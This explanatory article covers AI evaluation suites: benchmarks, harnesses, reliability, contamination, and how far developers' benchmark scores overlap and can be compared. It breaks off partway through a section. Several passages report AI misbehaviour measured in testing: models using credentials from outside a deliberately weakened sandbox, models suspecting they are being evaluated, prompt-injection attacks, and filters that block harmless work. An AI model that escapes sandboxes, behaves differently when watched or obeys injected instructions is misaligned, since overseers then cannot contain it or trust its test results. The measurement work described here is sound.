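# Coordination and overlap among AI evaluation suites

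## What is an AI evaluation suite, and who builds one?

An AI evaluation is any procedure that gives an AI model tasks or situations and scores what the model does. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of items and a fixed scoring rule, so that different people can put the same questions to different models. An organisation's suite is the set of evaluations it runs or reports together. AI companies cite benchmark scores when they launch a product and use other evaluations to decide how tightly to restrict it. Governments test models for dangerous skills. University researchers, independent testers and ranking websites also run their own tests.

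These suites were developed with little common planning, and a leading model is now tested on several of them around the time of its release. Some of the tests clearly repeat one another, while others share a name but measure different things. Telling these cases apart takes some vocabulary, and following a single test from question to published score introduces most of it.

### From one item to a reported score

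Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer's terminal. Each item consists of a task and a rule for marking it. In one item, the model has to train roberta-base, a small language model, on a labelled dataset with the UPET training method, using one pass through the data and five examples per label, and then report the resulting accuracy. LayerLens, which sells evaluation software, reports in *Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench (Terminus-2)* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 on this item. The company suggests that the model probably set up the training environment wrongly or failed to run the training as instructed, either of which would result in a 0.

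A language model only produces text, so another program has to turn that text into commands, run them and send back the output. This program, called the harness, also presents tasks to the model, gives it tools and records its answers. LayerLens used a harness called Terminus 2. The choice of harness can make a model more or less effective. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the "scaffolding" around a model as a set of tools, a prompting procedure and error handling.

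LayerLens then combined all the task scores into one figure, 58.8%. A model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators often repeat the whole evaluation. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic averaged its June 2026 coding scores for Claude Fable 5 over five trials.

Those June scores also show that a result can depend on more than skill. In a table compiled by R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0 and Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a later version of the benchmark. The two models have the same weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model), but Fable 5 has extra safety filters. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) notes that on 20.9% of trials a filter was triggered and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over. The score therefore reflects the model together with its filters, the harness and the version of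 the test.

Developers publish such figures in a system card, a document that reports their tests of a model at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long, and about one of those pages covers Terminal-Bench 2.1. Anthropic's suite is the full set of tests in the card, which also cover biological weapons, hacking, honesty, conversations about self-harm and many other subjects.

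Headlines that report a score usually leave out most of this detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to its origin. The figure is the accuracy on the advanced-math portion of MATH-500, one of a family of mathematics benchmarks, as reported by the ranking company Artificial Analysis. Two people who quote a "MATH" score could easily be referring to different tests.

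### Capability, tendency and safeguards

A construct is the ability or tendency that an evaluator wants to measure, such as mathematical skill or honesty. Evaluators can't observe either directly, as they could measure a person's height, so they infer it from answers to test items.

A capability test measures what a model can do when it makes a proper attempt. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, on a benchmark of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, and the model rediscovered 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

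A tendency test measures what a model does unprompted. For the same release, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in it, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. A lower score is better, and a very capable model can get one by not using the way out.

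Not every tendency is a safety problem. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a language model for code, reserves the term "unsafe propensities" for tendencies that emerge without explicit teaching and conflict with a model's intended use or safety standards. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), by contrast, includes a test of risk aversion. In one item, the model chooses among $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. No choice is correct, but each helps place the model on a scale from cautious to reckless.

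A safeguard test measures how well the protections around a model hold when somebody tries to get past them. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, ran 15 attacks that hid instructions in material the model would read. The probability of a successful attack was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Safeguards can also fail by blocking harmless work. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and says the newer filters are just as robust.

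These tests can pick up more than the property they are meant to measure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* gives the example of a system with excellent communication skills and little inclination to manipulate people. It will probably do badly on persuasion tasks, and an evaluator who sees only the score could mistake reluctance for inability. Developers deal with this partly by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the helpful-only version fell well short of the skill needed to run a covert influence campaign on its own, and that the finished model refused the same tasks. The tasks therefore provided evidence about both ability and willingness.

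Another weakness of tendency tests is that the model may notice it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The 3.1% figure therefore warrants some caution.

### Who builds and runs suites

Developers have the fullest access to their own models and run very large suites. Anthropic ran most of its Opus 5 evaluations in-house. Developers use the results to advertise a model and to decide what protections it needs before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of evaluations for "High" and "Critical" biological capability, two thresholds in the company's safety policy. In November 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High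 threshold for biology and chemistry, but that only Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

Outsiders often cannot tell how a developer uses evaluation scores to decide whether a model crosses a risk threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that its newest model falls short of the company's upper biological threshold, but complains that readers cannot tell what higher score would have changed that conclusion. Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the lower biological threshold, so it applies the corresponding protections anyway.

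Academic groups mostly publish benchmarks as research papers and use the results to support a scientific claim. For example, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (February 2026) introduces benchmarks for four tendencies: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red or blue, and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about). It uses them to argue that differences in tendency make systems with similar abilities perform differently, in predictable ways. Other organisations also include academic benchmarks in their suites. Anthropic's June card includes GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions from a university research project.

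A third-party evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests the developer's model, usually to check the developer's account of it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 cited testing by METR, a non-profit that studies how well AI systems work autonomously, as consistent with Anthropic's own judgement that the risk from automated AI research was low. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He thinks this estimate makes that kind of judgement hard to defend for Mythos 5.2. The estimate was for a different internal model, but he considers the two reasonably close in capability.

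Outside testers often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Their independence can also be a matter of degree. Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself, but it has also developed 12 safety tests jointly with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by the AAIMES Network, an international group of government evaluation bodies, asks evaluators to disclose such relationships.

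Government institutes test models mainly so that officials know what is coming, including in areas where the relevant knowledge is secret. Before it took its present name in February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute set out a plan to begin with automated tests that take a few days. If the early results looked worrying, it would move on to expert testing over one or two weeks, and then to work lasting several weeks. It considered the science too immature for its tests to certify a model as safe. It also said that it preferred areas where it would not duplicate work done elsewhere. The institute and two other outside testers, METR and Frontier Design, examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release.

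Leaderboard operators run the same tests on many companies' models and publish a ranking, mainly to help people choose a model. Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations in version 5 of its Intelligence Index. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the index shortly after launch with 59 points, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). In the June 2026 table on Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page, GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 73.20% to 70.04%. Many buyers would still prefer Claude Opus 4.8, because it cost $0.88 per test against $1.82 and took about eight minutes against 38.

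### Reliability, validity and worn-out tests

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement noise. For a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the AAIMES Network calculates a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. This is roughly the range one would expect from other sets of similar questions, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

Reliability also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. If the scores have a variance of 100 and noise accounts for 16 of it, reliability is 0.84. If the test and the noise stay the same but the scores move closer together, so that their variance is only 25, reliability drops to 0.36.

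Validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. A virology quiz could give consistent scores and still be poor evidence of whether a model can help someone with lab work. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, notes that a benchmark can give the same score every time while covering too little of what it is supposed to measure. Such problems seem to be common. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmark articles from leading conferences, found that researchers often define their key concepts poorly. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, only 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

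Benchmarks also become saturated, which means the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5.2 system card that its standard tests for disallowed content had become "relatively saturated", so it had built harder ones around cases that its existing models handled badly.

Contamination is the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on public visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, including ones from its public test set. A high score on those puzzles could reflect memorization, so the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2025) gives results from a semi-private set that Anthropic had not used in training.

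### Four kinds of overlap

Two evaluations can overlap in quite different senses, and evidence of one sort of overlap need not be evidence of another.

A benchmark is a shared instrument when several parties run it. For example, R&D World reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 81 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 on the leaderboard of Harbor, an evaluation project, and about 83 when Anthropic ran the benchmark. Shared software makes reruns easier. Rerunning a benchmark is a way to check how the first party conducted the test, but it adds no new questions.

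Evaluations with different names can share some of the same questions. Open LLM Leaderboard v2, as Reuel and colleagues point out, combines six independently maintained benchmarks. Anyone who cites both the composite and one of its components as separate evidence counts some of the answers twice.

Two instruments can also be meant to measure the same construct without sharing any questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of MATH and FrontierMath, which are both meant to measure mathematical skill. If both succeed, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. If it isn't, at least one is probably measuring something besides mathematical skill, or the scores are too noisy to compare.

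Finally, instruments can share a ranking, meaning they put models in much the same order even if they target different constructs. A law exam and a coding test would do this if the models that did better on one also tended to do better on the other. The first ranking would then largely predict the second.

Two statistics describe this last sort of overlap. Rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 (identical) through 0 (no relationship) to −1 (exactly reversed). For n models without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Explained variance, or R², is the share of the variation in one set of scores that can be predicted from another set. It depends on the size of the gaps between models' scores as well as their order.

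The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* has numbers small enough to work through by hand. These are the scores of three comparison models on the Human Pathogens Capabilities Test and the Virology Capabilities Test, in per cent:

| Model | Human pathogens | Virology |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.1 | 40.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.4 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 33.2 | 25.7 |

The order is the same in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1. The best straight-line prediction of the virology scores from the pathogen scores has squared errors that add up to about 14. The squared distances of the virology scores from their average add up to about 136, so R² is 1 − 14/136, or roughly 0.90.

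Neither figure shows that the two tests are redundant. Settling that question would take many more models and methods that account for noise. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder are 1.6 points apart on the virology test, with margins of error of 7.4 and 8.0 points. A rerun could easily swap their order, which would lower the rank correlation from 1 to 0.5.

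## How much do developers' evaluations overlap?

AI developers share a small set of benchmarks and report many more that none of their competitors use. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) had results from only one developer.

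Of the 146 benchmarks that only one developer used, 89 appeared in a single release. The developer reused the other 57 in later releases, so readers can follow its progress on them but can't compare it with anyone else's. About 68 benchmarks were used by two to five developers, and the remaining 17 or so by at least six of the 11.

Even the most common benchmarks appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, was the most common and appeared in 46.8%. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5%.

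### Why the lists differ

Some of this scatter is unavoidable. The 139 releases included models that produce images, audio or video, and these can't all take the same tests. Developers also start using new benchmarks quickly. More than a quarter of the benchmarks in the 2025 announcements came out that year, including all 12 that test strategic planning, so competitors had only months to adopt them.

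Baack and colleagues attribute much of the fragmentation to marketing. They argue that developers choose benchmarks that help them tell a story of progress, and that this makes models harder to compare. The way developers label benchmarks is better evidence of this motive than a count of benchmarks, which can't separate it from ordinary differences in what the models are for. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it as one. xAI first listed it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Alibaba has put it under instructions, "post-training" and "text". Someone comparing only these headings would not realise that the companies had run the same test.

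Counting benchmarks by name can also hide overlap. MMMLU is a translation of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. If one developer reports MMLU and another reports MMMLU, the count shows no overlap, although their models answered the same questions in different languages.

Developers' evaluations overlap more in subject than in name. Baack and colleagues classify ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks as testing mathematics at least in part. That is probably a slight overcount, since it includes GPQA Diamond, whose questions the same study lists as chemistry, physics and biology. Still, a developer who adds another popular benchmark to an announcement is quite likely to be adding more mathematics. Determining whether the old scores could have predicted the new one would take a separate statistical analysis.

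### The benchmarks that developers share

A second count started from the benchmarks that developers have in common. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used release reports from March and April 2026 to decide which benchmarks were important enough to check for errors. The reports covered five models: Anthropic's Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Zhipu's GLM-5.1, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax's M2.7.

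The team extracted every benchmark from the reports' headline capability tables and merged different names for the same benchmark, such as "SWE-bench Verified" and "SWEBench-V". They then kept only the benchmarks that at least two of the five reports cited. Finally, they removed by hand any remaining duplicates and anything outside the scope of their audit, which excluded audio, video and tests without a verifiable right answer. The final set contained at least 12 benchmarks, since the team later hand-checked a sample of errors from 12 of them. Because they removed benchmarks that were outside the audit's scope, the set understates how much the five developers' evaluations overlapped.

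The measured overlap depends partly on whether different editions of a benchmark count as one. Wang and colleagues treated every year's AIME competition as one benchmark, while Baack and colleagues counted AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 separately. If one developer reports the 2024 problems and another the 2025 problems, only Wang and colleagues' method counts this as an overlap. Merging the years makes sense for finding out whether two developers test the same skill, but less so for comparing their models, because the models answered different questions.

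The threshold of two reports is also fairly low, since a benchmark can pass it even if three of the five developers leave it out. Wang and colleagues justify it by assuming that developers choose benchmarks independently, so that a benchmark chosen twice must be important evidence of capability. That assumption seems doubtful, because a developer that wants to show its model beats a competitor's has a reason to use the benchmarks the competitor reported. Agreement between developers may therefore reflect custom as much as a shared judgement about quality.

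Some evidence suggests that a benchmark's popularity doesn't depend on its quality. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was the ninth most popular benchmark in 2025. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with peer-reviewed research. According to Baack and colleagues, more than 60% of the exam's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after that report.

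The audit by Wang and colleagues supports this. Their AI agent found major problems in 137 of the 500 questions it examined from Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 5 of 198 from GPQA Diamond. The agent also makes mistakes. Human reviewers who checked 56 of its major findings from various benchmarks fully agreed with 73% of them.

Developers can come to share a benchmark that one of them created. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix problems in real software projects, and it became the seventh most popular benchmark in the 2025 announcements. OpenAI has since stopped using it for internal evaluation and has given examples of tasks with unreliable grading. Developers who still report it are using the same tasks, with the same faults. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks their audit had flagged, average performance rose by 9.9% and the ranking of models changed.

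### Different groups, different favourites

The most popular benchmarks also vary between groups of developers. Baack and colleagues ranked benchmarks by multiplying the number of developers using each one by the number of releases mentioning it, then taking the square root. A benchmark that four developers used in 16 releases would score 8, while one that a single developer used in 25 releases would score 5. This stops companies that release many models from dominating the list. The table gives the ranks of six of the seven most popular benchmarks within each group. Anyone can download the weights of "open-weight" models, while the developers of "closed" models keep the weights private.

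| Benchmark | Western developers | Chinese developers | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| MMMU | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

AIME 2025 and SWE-bench Verified are about equally popular across all groups of developers. MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, ranks second among Western developers and 30th among Chinese ones. Differences between Western and Chinese developers are hard to separate from differences between closed and open-weight models, because Chinese developers release many of the open-weight models. Someone comparing a closed American model with an open Chinese one will find fewer shared scores than they would expect from the overall popularity list.

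The gap is wider between the leading developers and smaller ones. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) collected public scores for four leading models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max), three mid-sized ones and four Indian ones. The next table shows the best score it found in each group on seven general-purpose benchmarks, in per cent. A dash means the paper found no public score.

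| Benchmark | Leading models | Mid-sized models | Indian models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | – | – | 90.6 |
| MATH-500 | – | – | 98.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 91.6 | – | 81.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.1 | 87.2 | 78.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7 | 46.0 | 11.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5 | – | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2 | – | – |

Only GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam have scores from all three groups, and four of the seven benchmarks have scores from just one. Saturation explains part of this. The leading developers no longer report MMLU or MATH-500, while an Indian developer, Sarvam AI, still does. Its 98.6% on MATH-500 is strong but doesn't help much in judging how far the company is behind the leaders. The 53-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam is more informative.

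Even a full row doesn't mean that every developer in a group reported the benchmark, because the table shows only the best score. The dashes are harder to interpret because, as Agarwal and Jain point out, a developer may never have run the test, may have run it and kept the result private, or may have considered it unsuitable. Ten of the twelve organisations supported by the Indian government's programme for building such models had no public results in the areas the study covered. Their models could be weak, unfinished or untested in public.

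### Two parties, one model

When two developers both report GPQA Diamond scores, each has usually tested its own model, so neither has checked the other's score. To check a score, a second party has to run the same benchmark on the same model.

Two parties rarely report results for the same model on the same benchmark. The *Evaluation Cards* project of Reuel and colleagues combined public results from many sources into one database, which in June 2026 held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. These results covered 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, about 1.4% of all possible pairings. For 98.2% of the covered pairings, only one party had reported a result.

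That leaves about 900 pairings with results from several parties. Many involve a few popular benchmarks, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, accounts for 166. Checking a company's claims requires a score from the company and another from an outsider, and Reuel and colleagues found both for only 180 pairings.

When several parties report a score, they often disagree. Reuel and colleagues identified 181 groups of results in which different organisations had used the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of these groups (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5%. The share falls to 7.2% of all model-benchmark pairings with results from several parties, including those without directly comparable metrics.

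Neither figure is an error rate, because organisations often set up the same test differently and the 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark, however few questions it has. On a short benchmark, two careful evaluators' results could easily differ by more than the threshold by chance.

The database also lacks results that nobody submitted or collected, because it depends on leaderboards that the project copies, output from common evaluation software and voluntary contributions. It covers only language models, and it overrepresents English-language benchmarks and the largest models. Reuel and colleagues expect the missing results to differ systematically from the ones they have, but they haven't estimated how.

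Matching names is another problem, because sources refer to the same model or benchmark in different ways. When the team checked a sample of 200 benchmark names, its software had matched 77.4% correctly. The database misses an overlap if the software treats one benchmark as two, and can show a false disagreement if it treats two as one. Mixing up models can also create a false disagreement. For example, the database lists scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, from two organisations. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may not have tested the same model.

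With this many mismatches, the true share of pairings with several reports could be well above 1.8%. The figure is evidence that outside checks are scarce in the public record, but it is weaker evidence of exactly how scarce they are.

Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks (in which a model carries out a task over many steps), 12.5% on general benchmarks, and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Developers have been adopting agentic benchmarks fastest, so readers often have no independent check on a company's newest claims. A developer's private safety tests may never enter the database, so the 0.8% figure doesn't show that outsiders check nearly all safety testing.

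### Internal tests and safety evaluations

The counts of announcements and release reports provide little information about safety testing. Baack and colleagues deliberately left out system cards, where developers describe most of their safety tests, and Wang and colleagues used only the tables of headline capabilities. The length of Anthropic's June card suggests that the omission is large. OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for biological and cyber risks, but they could be using entirely different questions.

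Some testing doesn't appear in any public document. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks (*Between Rigor and Reality*, 2026). Four worked in industry at the time and one in academia. They specialised in evaluation methods, mental health, human well-being, bias and toxicity, and pluralism.

The industry participants said their companies needed safety evaluations to make important decisions, but the evaluations they described didn't include published benchmarks. They relied on internal tests that drew on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), product usage records, and user feedback. One participant thought companies often publish safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign. Another had found many of these benchmarks "quite lacking".

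The audit by Wang and colleagues gives some independent support to that second complaint. It found major problems in 42.2% of the tasks it examined from 22 safety and alignment benchmarks, the highest rate of any field and three times the rate for coding. The rate may be inflated because the auditing agent checks for clear instructions and fair grading, while safety questions often have no agreed answer. In the interviews, the academic participant said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. A company might reasonably prefer to study its own users' conversations rather than rely on these benchmarks.

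If internal testing of this kind is common, public counts could understate or overstate overlap. Two companies might have written nearly identical tests for the same danger without either knowing, or their private tests might have even less in common than their public ones. The creators of public benchmarks may not know who uses them, either. One participant had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but didn't know whether any developer had adopted it.

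Five interviews can show that some companies work this way, but not how many. If only half of the safety benchmark developers in industry relied on internal tests, four chosen at random would still all do so one time in 16. The participants weren't a random sample, as Li and colleagues found them through professional contacts and social media. None of them specialised in biological weapons or hacking, where companies may rely on published tests more or less than they do for toxicity. The interviewers asked mainly how people build and update benchmarks. They didn't compare different companies' internal tests, so the interviews provide no estimate of how much those tests overlap.

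## Are scores on the same benchmark comparable across developers?

Scores from different developers are comparable only if the developers ran the benchmark in much the same way, and often they didn't. Each developer has to decide which tasks to include, which tools to give the model, how long it can reason and how many attempts to count. The effect of these decisions on a score ranges from almost nothing to more than the gap between rival models. Reuel and colleagues found that scores from different organisations differed by more than 5% in about half of the groups they could compare, and these decisions probably account for many of those differences.

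### Tasks, tools and attempts on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source software projects, and automatic tests check whether a model's changes have solved each problem. Developers haven't always used all 500. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI about its own runs, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks and OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477. Epoch AI itself uses 484, leaving out 16 that don't run reliably on its computers, typically because the tests need internet access or the required software versions conflict.

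Anthropic moved to the full set of tasks with Claude 4. According to the notes to its *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), the scores for OpenAI's models still came from 477 tasks.

The number of missing tasks limits how far apart scores on the two versions can be. A model that solves 382 of OpenAI's 477 tasks scores 80.1%. On all 500, it would score 76.4% if it failed the other 23 and 81.0% if it solved them all. The real effect is probably much smaller. GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on a public leaderboard that used every task. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks and calculates that the model would have scored 59.8% without them.

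Omitted tasks matter more when the best models score close to the maximum. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%, all run in the same harness. The gap between first and third place is four of the 500 tasks, fewer than the 23 that OpenAI left out for GPT-5.

Anthropic also changed the tools and the reasoning settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one tool for running commands, one for editing files and one for planning. Anthropic dropped the planning tool for Claude 4 and ran the benchmark without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. In February 2026, Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 at the maximum effort setting and averaged the results of 25 runs. It averaged most of the other results in that system card over five runs, and went back to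 five runs of SWE-bench Verified for Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4 scored 72.5% and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, but these changes make it hard to tell how much of the increase came from a better model.

The change in the number of runs is the least worrying, because averaging over more runs makes a score steadier without systematically raising or lowering it. Random variation in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so using 25 runs instead of five cuts it by slightly more than half.

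A developer can raise its score substantially by making several attempts at each task and picking the best one. For its "high compute" scores, Anthropic had Claude 4 models make several attempts in parallel, threw out those that broke tests the model was allowed to see, and had another model choose among the rest. This raised Opus 4 from 72.5% to 79.4% and Sonnet 4 from 72.7% to 80.2%. Sonnet 4's high-compute score from May 2025 is almost the same as Opus 4.6's ordinary score from nine months later, so someone who compared the two without reading the notes would see hardly any progress.

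Even the wording of the instructions affects the score. When Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to use its tools "ideally more than 100 times", write its own tests first and look for root causes, its score rose from 80.8% to 81.4%. That gain of 0.6 points is nearly as large as the model's 0.8-point lead over GPT-5.2 in the card's summary table. The table's notes give the settings for Opus 4.6 but not those behind GPT-5.2's score on this benchmark, so such a small lead is weak evidence that Opus 4.6 performs better.

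Finally, a developer can use part of a benchmark for another purpose. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic lists a "hard subset" of SWE-bench Verified among its tests of AI research ability. A model could do badly on that subset and still do well on the full benchmark.

### How an easier format can hide a difference

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks models to troubleshoot problems in laboratory protocols. When OpenAI tested o3, released in April 2025, it used a version with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested the two models on the version it recommends, in which a model has to identify every correct answer. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out that o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44% on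 that version.

Because the format scores only a single answer, a model that identifies one correct statement gets the same mark as a model that could explain why each of the other options is right or wrong. A model can also get that mark by elimination or guessing.

In the multiple-response format, a model that misjudges one statement gets the whole question wrong, so a small difference in knowledge can produce a larger difference in score. Suppose that each question has five statements and that a model judges each one independently. A model that is right about 81% of statements would get all five right 35% of the time (0.81⁵), and one that is right about 85% would do so 44% of the time. The four-point difference in knowledge becomes a nine-point difference in score, though real questions won't follow this pattern exactly.

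Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-answer version may have been saturated. Since 59% is far below the maximum, this would mean that both models had answered nearly every question they could get right in that format, and that the rest were faulty or too hard for either. That is possible, but the format wasn't the only thing that changed. OpenAI ran one version and SecureBio ran the other, and OpenAI used an early edition with slightly different questions. Noise may also have contributed, since two weaker models' margins of error on this test in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* were nearly as large as the gap between o1 and o3.

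Still, a reader who had only OpenAI's system card would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving virology problems, but SecureBio's results suggest it was better. This difference matters to a company that restricts models according to their biological skills.

A test's format can also distort comparisons between models and people. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models, so Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But Reed and colleagues say in a note to their chart that, on the virology test, the experts took the harder multiple-response version while Gemini took the single-answer version.

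### What three model reports disclosed in 2025

Readers can allow for differences like these only if developers describe how they ran their tests. Reed and two colleagues examined how well three developers did this in spring 2025. They compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. The three researchers had helped write STREAM a few months after the first of those reports came out.

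STREAM's criteria cover, for example, how many questions a benchmark has, who or what marked the answers, how the evaluators got the best performance from the model, and how well humans do. For most of the benchmarks, two analysts independently judged whether the report satisfied each criterion fully, partially or not at all. All three authors then met to settle disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment.

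Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partially met by at least one. No report came close to meeting 16 for any one benchmark. OpenAI at least partially met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its ProtocolQA test, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

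All three developers used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but they also left out different information. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals. OpenAI explained that it had changed ProtocolQA from a multiple-choice test to an open-ended one, but it didn't explain how its choice of format could affect the virology scores.

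None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, fully describing how the evaluators prompted and equipped the model, and stating what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Mowshowitz later made a similar complaint about Anthropic's biological threshold. The lack of sample questions is most serious for private tests. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 included 33 private questions on biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether these tested recall of facts or ability to plan.

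Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold such details, because a sample question could help an attacker or end up in training data. Reed and colleagues recommend removing the sensitive parts, or letting an independent party check the full details and publicly vouch for them.

Three reports are too few to describe the whole industry, and the selection favoured companies that disclosed a lot. Some competitors published too little to compare. The scores also depend on the judgement of people who helped design the standard. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 fits that impression, at least for capability tests. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it gives the harness, the number of attempts, the time limits and the memory of the machines.

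### One model, two harnesses

The harness, the software around a model, can affect scores much more than the choice of tasks does. When Anthropic described its SWE-bench work on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it noted that other companies had greatly improved the same model's results by optimising this software.

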